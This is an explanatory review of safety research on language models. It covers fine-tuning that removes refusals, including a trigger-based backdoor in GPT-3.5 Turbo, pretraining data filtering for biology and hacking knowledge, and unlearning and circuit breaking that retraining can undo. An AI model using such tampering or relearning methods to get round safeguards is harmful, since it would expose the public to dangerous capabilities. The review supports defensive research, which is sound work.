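| One harmless dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Another harmless dataset | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

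Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on ten took only five updates to the weights. By comparison, the developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training. None of the test instructions appeared in the harmful training data, so the models had generalised from a few examples to many kinds of harmful requests.

Screening the training data for harmful content would not have solved the problem. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no openly harmful text raised the rate of harmful responses from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged the examples. The harmless datasets weakened the models' refusals less, but the people using them had no reason to expect any damage. Refusals to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning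 were consistently among the weakest afterwards.

Newer models showed the same weakness in later experiments. In November 2026, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models with between three and eight billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. The models were not very safe to begin with, complying with an average of 52% of malicious-code requests, but fine-tuning raised this to 95%. In one model, harmful examples on general subjects weakened refusals of malicious code more than harmful examples about code did, so a developer cannot judge the risk from the subject of the training data.

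These models are small by current standards, so the results give little direct evidence about the largest ones. They also don't suggest that refusals become more durable with size. In one comparison of models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models lost their trained behaviour faster at first.

### Why does harmless training weaken refusals?

A likely explanation is that safety training changes the model only slightly, and later training does nothing to preserve that change. Lee and colleagues showed, in work on toxicity, that preference training can alter a model's behaviour while barely changing its weights. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that much of the change that produces refusals affects only the first few words of an answer. A harmless dataset consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers. Each update on this data makes the model more likely to begin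 by answering, and nothing in the data trains it to keep refusing dangerous requests.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for this change inside Llama-3-8B. Like Zhao and colleagues, they found separate directions in the model's internal activity for the harmfulness of a request and for compliance with it, and in the middle layers these were almost at right angles. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's activity in response to harmful requests moved strongly towards compliance but only slightly towards the pattern for harmless requests, and the two kinds of request were still easy to tell apart. The model could therefore still mostly recognise harm, but it had become more likely to answer.

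This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that recognition of harm also survives harmful fine-tuning. But after that fine-tuning, their models refused an average of 59% of harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous, up from 4%. This is harder to explain as a general increase in compliance. Training on harmful examples may damage a model's judgement about what to refuse as well as weaken its refusals.

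Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, both compatible with this account. A network may forget an earlier task while learning a new one, or training for helpfulness may conflict directly with training for harmlessness. They also found that larger and less stable updates to the weights generally reduced safety more, as one would expect if the updates were overwriting a delicate adjustment.

### Do models drift back to their pretraining?

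Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training not only disturbs the safety adjustment but also pulls the model back towards what it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency "elasticity".

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so its compression of a dataset shows how well it fits that dataset. They consider a model that has to fit a very large pretraining dataset, a much smaller safety dataset and a tiny new one. As the new dataset grows, the fit to the other two gets worse, at rates related roughly by

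rate of loss on safety data ≈ k × rate of loss on pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

The theorem assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge needs empirical study. It also describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once. Real training uses them one after another, so the order could affect the result in ways the theorem doesn't capture.

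They tested the claim in two ways. First, they saved versions of a model at different points during fine-tuning and trained each version on the outputs of another. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, the training loss was lower when a later version learned from an earlier one than the other way round. They conclude that it is easier to return a model to an earlier state than to move it to a later one. However, some of the differences were tiny, and an earlier version's outputs might be easier to predict.

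In the second test, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, then on up to 2,000 examples of its opposite. They did this with safe and unsafe replies, and with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour performed better at first, but lost the behaviour faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the model settling near its pretraining behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

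This test shows that safety training can be quick to reverse, and that more of it does not necessarily last longer. It is weaker evidence that models return toward their pretrained state, because the researchers trained them on unsafe examples, which could make them less safe without any pull from the original data. Training on neutral data and measuring the distance to the base model would be a more direct test. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples.

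If Ji and colleagues are right, the contents of the pretraining data matter even for a safety-trained model, because that data determines what behavior the model drifts toward. They say that cleaning the data is effective, but that it isn't cost-effective. Whether a model trained on filtered data resists harmful training any better is a separate question for experiments.

### Can a developer keep refusals in place?

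The simplest defence is to include refusals in the new training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 23.0% of the time instead of 91.8%. For one of the harmless datasets, adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was still 22.1%. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

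A developer can also remove the training examples most likely to weaken refusals. Zhang and colleagues propose scoring each harmless example by how far it would push the model towards compliance. Training on high-scoring examples greatly reduced safety, while training on low-scoring ones preserved it. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to be the riskiest. Removing them could make the model less useful to a customer who wants long answers.

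Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, leaves the customer's data alone and changes the training objective. Before training begins, the provider chooses eight harmful requests and writes one refusal to use for all of them. Each update then minimises

error on the customer's data + 0.6 × change in the first token's probabilities + error in predicting the full refusal

The second and third terms are measured on the eight requests. The second keeps the model's first-token probabilities close to those of the original model, and the third trains it to complete its refusal. The researchers applied SafeHold and five earlier defences while training on the 300 harmful examples. The table gives averages over the five models, with three benchmarks for harmful requests and one for ordinary programming problems.

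| Model | Harmful requests complied with | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| Harmful training, no defence | 95.1% | 38.2% |
| Vaccine | 93.9% | 35.1% |
| SafeMERGE | 82.8% | 34.5% |
| SBR | 73.1% | 36.8% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 49.8% | 33.4% |
| LiSA | 47.4% | 34.8% |
| SafeHold | 23.1% | 48.4% |

SafeHold left the models safer on average than they were originally, probably because its extra terms are themselves a form of safety training and the original models had much room to improve. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests to 2.7%. Both extra terms were necessary. Compliance was 71.9% with only the first-token term and 43.3% with only the full-refusal term. Keeping the first-token term but training only the first word of the refusal gave 61.7% compliance. This is further evidence that protecting the opening of an answer is not enough.

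The defence was sensitive to its settings. For one model, compliance was 34.8% with the standard weight on the full refusal, but 69.7% with half that weight and 59.2% with double. Another model still complied with 32–45% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. The main results also come from a single harmful dataset, so they do not show how well the defence would handle other data.

The most important condition for this defense is that the provider runs the training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can include the extra terms in the training objective for every customer, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. Even a provider that tests each model after training may miss a problem. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% of the same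 requests when they contained a hidden trigger.

### Are the answers competent once refusals are gone?

The danger from a model that stops refusing depends on the answers it gives, but most of these experiments measure compliance and do not check whether the answers would work. GPT-4 judged whether replies followed harmful instructions and broke the developers' rules, which did not require anyone to test the replies. Tian and colleagues counted a reply as harmful compliance if it engaged with the request, even if the harm was not clearly severe. Under either method, a confident but useless set of instructions could count as a success for the attacker.

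Indirect evidence suggests that models mostly keep their competence after harmful training. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, such training without a defence lowered the average programming score only from 42.0% to 38.2%. Three models lost between five and seven percentage points, one gained more than five, and the fifth, which had solved few problems to begin with, fell from 7.3% to 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Lermen and colleagues in which malicious fine-tuning removed safeguards without harming general reasoning. Both results concern ordinary abilities, and harmful training could affect dangerous ones differently.

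Ten examples are also too few to contain the facts needed to answer harmful requests in 11 categories, so any correct details in the answers must come mainly from what the model already knew. The password-locked models gave more direct evidence of this, because the researchers could measure the hidden skill and a single demonstration often restored most of it.

Further training can still lower the quality of a model's answers. Qi and colleagues found that additional passes through a harmless dataset did not keep raising the rate of harmful answers, and suggested that overfitting had impaired the model's ability to produce them. Three defences in the SafeHold comparison left one model repeating itself so badly that it solved no programming problems.

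How much this matters depends on the harm. A model that has lost its refusals can produce insults immediately, but a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 may not know enough to give correct instructions for making a pathogen. The same loss would be much more serious in a model as knowledgeable as Claude Mythos 5.1, even if removing its refusals took the same amount of training.

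## Does filtering the training data remove the capability?

An attacker who strips the refusals from a safety-trained model gains access to whatever the model learned in pretraining. Filtering the training data should prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Experiments show that filtering can keep specialised knowledge out of a model, which then has to learn it more or less from scratch. Filtering can therefore remove a capability, but a model that already knows a great deal can learn a new subject with little additional training, so an attacker may still be able to teach it the missing material.

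### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could prevent them from acquiring knowledge of dual-use biology. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens and varied only which documents they removed from the data.

The filter begins with a list of technical terms that another language model drew up from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. About 92% of the documents in the pretraining corpus contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in without further checks. The researchers could delete all the others, or pass them to a classifier and delete only those it flagged. They had trained the classifier on about 198,000 examples of sensitive biology, ordinary biology and general text. The whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 specialised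 chips.

The "strong" filter used only the list of terms and removed 8.4% of pretraining documents. The "weak" filter was the same for most of the training, but the classifier restored about half of the flagged documents in a final stage of 50 billion tokens.

The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge indirectly, by asking for facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones. A model can beat random guessing on these questions without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random. The researchers therefore made two stricter tests. The first left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second was a fill-in test, in which the model never saw the options together and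 the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each one separately.

On the fill-in test, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

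The researchers then trained the models further on the same 24,453 documents, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, because a filtered model has much less hidden knowledge for such training to uncover.

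The researchers tried to improve on filtering by having an AI model rewrite the biology documents with false information and adding the results to the final stage of training. They hoped to make the models confidently wrong. This brought no clear benefit, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to use clues in the questions.

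These results have several limits. The unfiltered model was not very capable, because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the original benchmark. None of the models could hold a conversation or carry out a task, so the tests measured only factual knowledge. The list of terms also came from documents published with the benchmark, so the filter fitted the test unusually well. A developer that had to decide for itself which material was dangerous would probably miss more of it.

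### Reading a 33% drop

In the same month, August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published their test of filtering out information about weapons. The 33% reduction they reported is relative to guessing. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered model 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The share of the model's above-chance performance that survived was therefore

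(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The unfiltered model had little knowledge of these subjects, and filtering removed only a third of it. The filtered model answered about three fewer questions correctly in every hundred. The margin of error on each score was 0.4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues' filter may have been weaker than O'Brien and colleagues' partly because the two teams set their filters differently. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting at which they saw no significant loss in harmless abilities. These included chemistry and biology, which suffered first when the filter was too aggressive.

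The researchers had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so they had language models write some. On these artificial examples, a large model following written instructions was the best classifier, narrowly ahead of a small model fine-tuned for the task. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it only to recheck documents the small model had flagged. Filtering with this recheck unexpectedly raised the trained model's score on the harmful questions slightly. The researchers suggest that real web documents differ from the artificial ones. If so, a developer cannot judge a filter by its accuracy on a set of examples and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether it works.

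Chen and colleagues did not try to restore the missing knowledge with further training, and left that to later work.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filters can miss harmful knowledge that appears in small pieces. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from short French passages in English documents. A filter that works on whole documents has to either delete the entire document or keep the passage, while one that works on tokens can hide the passage and keep the rest.

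Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could make a model as bad at predicting medical text as document filtering did, while doing less damage to its ability to predict biology text.

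They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a ratio:

Compute slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The largest model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. With the form of token filtering that blanks out medical tokens, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

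The figure of 7,000 presumably depends on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one trained, since the models covered about two orders of magnitude in computation. It does not measure the computation needed to undo the filter. An attacker could fine-tune the model on medical text alone, without repeating pretraining, most of which has nothing to do with medicine.

The differences were much smaller when Rathi and Radford trained the models further on medical text. They measured how much text each filtered model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one, and compared this with the amount needed by a model treated with a leading method of deleting knowledge after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as the model with deleted knowledge, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. Filtering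 that causes a 30-fold slowdown in pretraining can therefore have only a small advantage over deletion once an attacker starts training.

Token filtering also depends on good labels. The researchers' best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and even a small increase in random errors made filtering considerably less effective. A stricter setting can make up for a poor classifier. It removes nearly all the unwanted text and a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the experiments, however, stricter filtering also made the models worse at everything.

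### The price of relearning

In October 2026, a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the least encouraging result for filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to predict hidden parts of protein sequences. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up less than 5% of the training entries.

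The filter made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. At 3 billion parameters, it also made them worse at judging how mutations change viral proteins. But much of the damage came from a single family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had learned unusually well. For some other families, the filtered models judged mutations almost as well as the unfiltered ones.

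They then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences until the models performed as well as unfiltered ones of the same size. The table shows what this took for the group of viral proteins that needed the most compute to recover. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The study gives the cost for the largest model, and the other costs are calculated at the same rate.

| Model size | Computation to match the unfiltered model | Approximate cost |
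|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion parameters | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

After further training on laboratory measurements of mutations, the retrained 3-billion-parameter model also performed almost exactly like a model trained on viral proteins from the start. The only side effect the researchers found was slightly worse performance on non-viral proteins.

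This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The genome model Evo 2 was trained on filtered data, and its weights are public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) notes that the Evo models were initially poor at predicting the effects of mutations in the viruses their developers had left out of the training data. But Scale, an AI company that took part in the research, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. If so, filtering weakened the capability but did not fully remove it. It is hard to tell how much came back, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison. The protein study avoided this problem by training both filtered and unfiltered versions.

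### Why retraining worked for proteins but not for O'Brien's models

The protein study and O'Brien's seem to contradict each other, but their retraining budgets were similar. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. O'Brien's retraining therefore took about

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 13 exaFLOPs

This is slightly less than the lowest estimate for the largest protein model, and O'Brien's models were more than twice as big. The protein study estimates that one such run costs about $50. The filtered models were still well below the unfiltered one when the run ended, so $50 is better read as the price of a partial recovery than as roughly the price of reversing O'Brien's filter, which is how the study treats it. The cost of a full recovery is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run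 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

They think that getting good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computation. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they are fairly harmless proxies. Collecting truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly in public databases, though the protein study's $80 does not include the cost of finding and preparing them. Filtering should therefore last longest when the removed material is also hard to find elsewhere. If the developer removed it from a public web corpus, an attacker can in principle collect it from the same place.

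The studies also measured recovery differently. The protein models were retrained on viral sequences and then tested on predicting other viral sequences, so they were retrained on the task being tested. Rathi and Radford likewise retrained their models on medical text and measured how well they predicted medical text. O'Brien's models were retrained on scientific documents but tested on answering questions, which is less similar to their training. This can explain only part of the difference, because the protein models also recovered their ability to judge mutations, which they were not directly retrained to do, and did so with less computation.

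In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, but the protein study found the opposite. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining, while the protein models all had the same amount. A larger model could need more text to recover, yet that text could still be a smaller share of a much larger total.

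It is also unclear how much it would cost to recover the capability in the largest models. For protein models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued, retraining a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $8,000. But the cost rose faster between 150 and 650 million parameters, and if that steeper trend returned, retraining could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would still stop only some attackers.

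### A filtered model that can still hack

Computer security is harder to filter than biology. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly three trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed data related to cybersecurity from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming.

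Moonshot tested the filtered model on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. It scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. Its failure rate was twice as high (19.0% against 9.5%), but it still succeeded about four times out of five and beat Moonshot's previous model.

The most likely reason is that finding and exploiting a vulnerability depends mainly on understanding code, an ability Moonshot deliberately kept. A model that can trace how a program handles its input can notice when the program handles it wrongly, even if it has read little about security. Some relevant text may also have escaped the filter, and a test on which the unfiltered model scores above 90% may be too easy to show the full difference.

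Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest goal than removing the capability. A model can meet that standard and still be good at cyberattacks if a stronger one is already available. The company also argued that open models help organisations find and repair flaws in their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A filter that made the model useless for attacks would probably have removed much of this benefit too.

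### Looking up what the model never learned

Even if a filter works perfectly and nobody retrains the model, a user can put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract, while models with circuit breaking often failed even with it. Combining the two methods resisted the widest range of attacks, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

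This weakness could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get better answers than the public gets from the same model. The developer of an open-weight model can't control what people connect to it.

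In 2025 the researchers did not think that giving the model text made much difference to the danger, because an attacker who could find the right document could also read it without the model's help. When the University of Oxford announced their results, Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

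In autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) argued in a post on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing data or supply it in the prompt. O'Brien worries that the 2025 paper painted "a too rosy picture" by emphasising what filtering could do over how attackers could get round it.

The change of mind comes from how models are now used. The argument about search tools assumed a chatbot that mostly passed on facts. O'Brien already knows how to program but still gets enormous help from a group of Claude agents that run experiments day and night. Similarly, an attacker who has the right documents might gain little from having a model explain them but a great deal from having it do the work. Filtering facts out of the training data doesn't prevent this if the attacker can easily supply them.

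O'Brien also fears that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. One person in the discussion asked which companies were doing so, because they had seen few open-weight developers say much about filtering. Someone also suggested Moonshot as a possible example, since headlines reported that it had curbed hacking but its own test showed a fairly small effect. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but become less effective as models improve. A robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. O'Brien thinks this requires new science beyond the known techniques.

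### Can a capable model work out what is missing?

A model might also reconstruct missing knowledge without the user supplying it. A commenter raised this objection in 2025 under O'Brien's original announcement of the filtering results. A model that has never read about a weapon may still know the physics and chemistry behind it. If a user describes what the weapon should do without naming it, the model might design one from first principles. The commenter argued that a developer could prevent this only by removing the underlying science or weakening the model's general reasoning, because the model would use the same abilities for harmless problems.

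The objection included the caveat that language models had so far been bad at this kind of invention. Claude Mythos 5's success on the gene-therapy task suggests that they are now much better at it.

The protein study offers some evidence on both sides. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models became worse mainly at those families, and learning about the others did not make up for it. This suggests that the models depended on seeing each family in training. But filtered models got better at judging mutations in viral proteins after training on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins alone. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. Permitted data therefore restored part of the ability,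 even though the models were far too small to reason about the missing information.

How much a model can reconstruct probably depends on the kind of knowledge. It can derive a consequence of well-known principles by thinking long enough. The result of a particular experiment is much harder to derive, and much practical laboratory knowledge consists of such results, which people found by trying several things to see which one worked. A model that can only reason may narrow down the possibilities but would still have to guess among them. If it can run experiments, or direct a person who runs them, it could find the answer as the original researchers did.

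Rathi and Radford warn that although filtering has so far been more effective in larger models, this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful found with a search tool. They think filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, and the extra text would make this easier for an output filter to detect. This advantage applies only when the developer runs the model and can check its reasoning.

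For this reason, the objection is a stronger argument against relying on filtering alone than against filtering in general. Reconstruction takes time and can go wrong, and a user without expertise may not notice the mistakes. It is a serious problem mainly with the strongest models and with people who can run them unsupervised.

### Why filtering works for facts but not for willingness

Filtering has worked much better against specialised knowledge than against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined this contrast using models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data without toxic and other harmful text. Some of these filtered models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. A series of examples in the prompt could also lead them to give harmful answers.

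O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to how few documents contain a given specialised fact. Without those documents, a model cannot easily make up for the loss from the rest of its training data. But it can put together an insult from ordinary words and learn from millions of harmless instructions to do what people ask, so a developer cannot remove these abilities by deleting a small set of documents.

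For the same reason, a filtered model without safety training will be just as likely to answer a dangerous question when a user supplies the missing facts.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, because O'Brien and colleagues tested one kind of knowledge, and their models differed from Maini's in size and training as well as in what the filter removed. But it fits the results from other subjects. Medicine and viral proteins depend on details that a model has to learn from its training data, and filtering weakened performance on both. Hacking depends more on general skill, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability.

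Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, also found that deleting examples of an unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often did surprisingly little to remove the behaviour. For two of the traits they studied, deleting a small set of prompts did not work, but replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a different model did. The model also learned the behaviour from examples that looked harmless, which a filter would not flag.

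## Can a capability be removed once it has been learned?

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer whose model has already learned the dangerous material. Several methods are meant to remove it afterwards. Those that only adjust the trained model have mostly hidden the capability rather than removed it. The methods that work nearly as well as filtering either train a largely new model or require the developer to choose, before pretraining, where in the network the dangerous knowledge will be stored.

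### Training a model to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. The developer collects a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. In privacy work, the forget set contains the exact records to delete, such as one person's data. In safety work, it is a small sample of a much wider behaviour that the model should lose entirely. Siddiqui and colleagues note that this makes success hard to define and measure.

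One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, minimises a loss with two parts:

Loss = −(prediction error on the forget set) + α × (prediction error on the retain set)

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction error. The minus sign makes training raise that error on the forget set, while the second part keeps it low on the retain set. The number α sets the weight of the second part.

A low loss doesn't show that the knowledge has gone. Suppose the forget set contains the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Each update makes the model less likely to write "1948", and the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches zero. But a model that had never learned the date would choose 1948 over 1949 about half the time. A model that almost always avoids 1948 must still hold some information about the right answer. Similarly, a person faking a memory problem can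 be found out by scoring worse than chance on a test.

Other methods avoid this clue. Entropy maximisation trains the model to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens when it reads forget-set text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on that text in a random direction. However, according to *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to new questions are enough to reveal any remaining knowledge. Methods that intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights, preserve general ability but may leave the knowledge in place.

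### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking disrupts the internal activity that produces a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) start with two copies of a model. They freeze one and train the other through adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They run the same text through both copies and compare the internal activations at chosen layers.

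On benign text, training keeps the new copy's activations close to the original's. On harmful text, it turns them away from their original direction until the two are at right angles. The loss is

Loss = c₁ × max(0, cos(original, new)) on harmful text + c₂ × distance(original, new) on benign text

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops training from pushing the cosine below 0. At the start, all the weight is on the harmful text. By the end, c₁ has fallen by half and c₂ has risen to equal it.

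A model trained with circuit breaking may still begin a harmful answer, but the training disrupts the activations it would need to continue coherently. The developer doesn't have to anticipate the prompt, because the disruption depends on what the model is writing. This addresses the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in refusals, which protect mainly the first few words of an answer. When a harmful answer was already under way, the ordinary safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B continued it 84.9% of the time, and the version with circuit breaking did so 3.3% of the time. Averaged over ten kinds of test, harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while scores for general ability dropped by less than 1%. Refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

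Zou and colleagues intended the method for content a model should never produce, and for single exchanges, not long conversations. It worked less well on kinds of harm unlike those in its training data. They describe it as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output, but they never tested this by retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues ran such a test, retraining on even harmless text quickly undid the protection.

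The likely reason is that the adapters redirect the original network without erasing what it learned. Harmless text contains nothing that would trigger the redirection, so training on it can weaken the redirection without increasing the model's error. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a more general explanation, based on 50 unlearning runs followed by the same retraining. Forgetting survived if it had not disturbed the model's general performance, but retraining could usually reverse forgetting achieved after performance on the retain set had worsened by as little as 0.1%. If that explanation is right, training on ordinary text may restore knowledge by repairing the general damage that had hidden it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead attributes such failures to syntax, so the cause is not settled.

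### Telling hidden facts from deleted ones

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell whether retraining recovers knowledge the model still had or teaches it again. They chose facts that give almost no information about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After making a model unlearn all of these facts, they retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest.

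To test whether unlearning deleted a set of facts, researchers can retrain the model on some of them and test it on the rest. The retraining data neither contains nor implies the remaining facts, so the model could not recover them if they had been deleted. If it answers correctly, the facts must still have been in its weights. The retraining undoes a general tendency not to state the facts, so the model starts stating the others too.

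Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birth years to check that learning one fact does not help a model answer questions about another. They took a model that had never seen any of these birth years and retrained it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and measured

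Recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them

with both models retrained in the same way. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. Guessing alone produces a rate above zero, but not one this high. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of about 36%. Unlearning harder did not solve the problem. With RMU, the facts still came back when the treatment was so strong that the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep had fallen to 25%.

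The invented birthdays gave a different result. Deeb and Roger had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them. RMU still mostly hid them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to erase. Evaluations that insert made-up facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on real dangerous knowledge.

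A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts had been deleted, because if a model hid each fact in a separate place, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case for the test by making a model hide particular people's birthdays while still giving others. The model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% before retraining and 83% afterwards. The test also works only for separate facts, not for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the others.

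### Later evaluations

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on another version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, before and after attempts to recover the knowledge. Some attempts changed only the prompt, and others changed the model's weights or activations. The table shows four of the methods, including TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. The last column is a score for the quality of longer answers.

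| Method | After unlearning | Best recovery by prompt | Best recovery by altering the model | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

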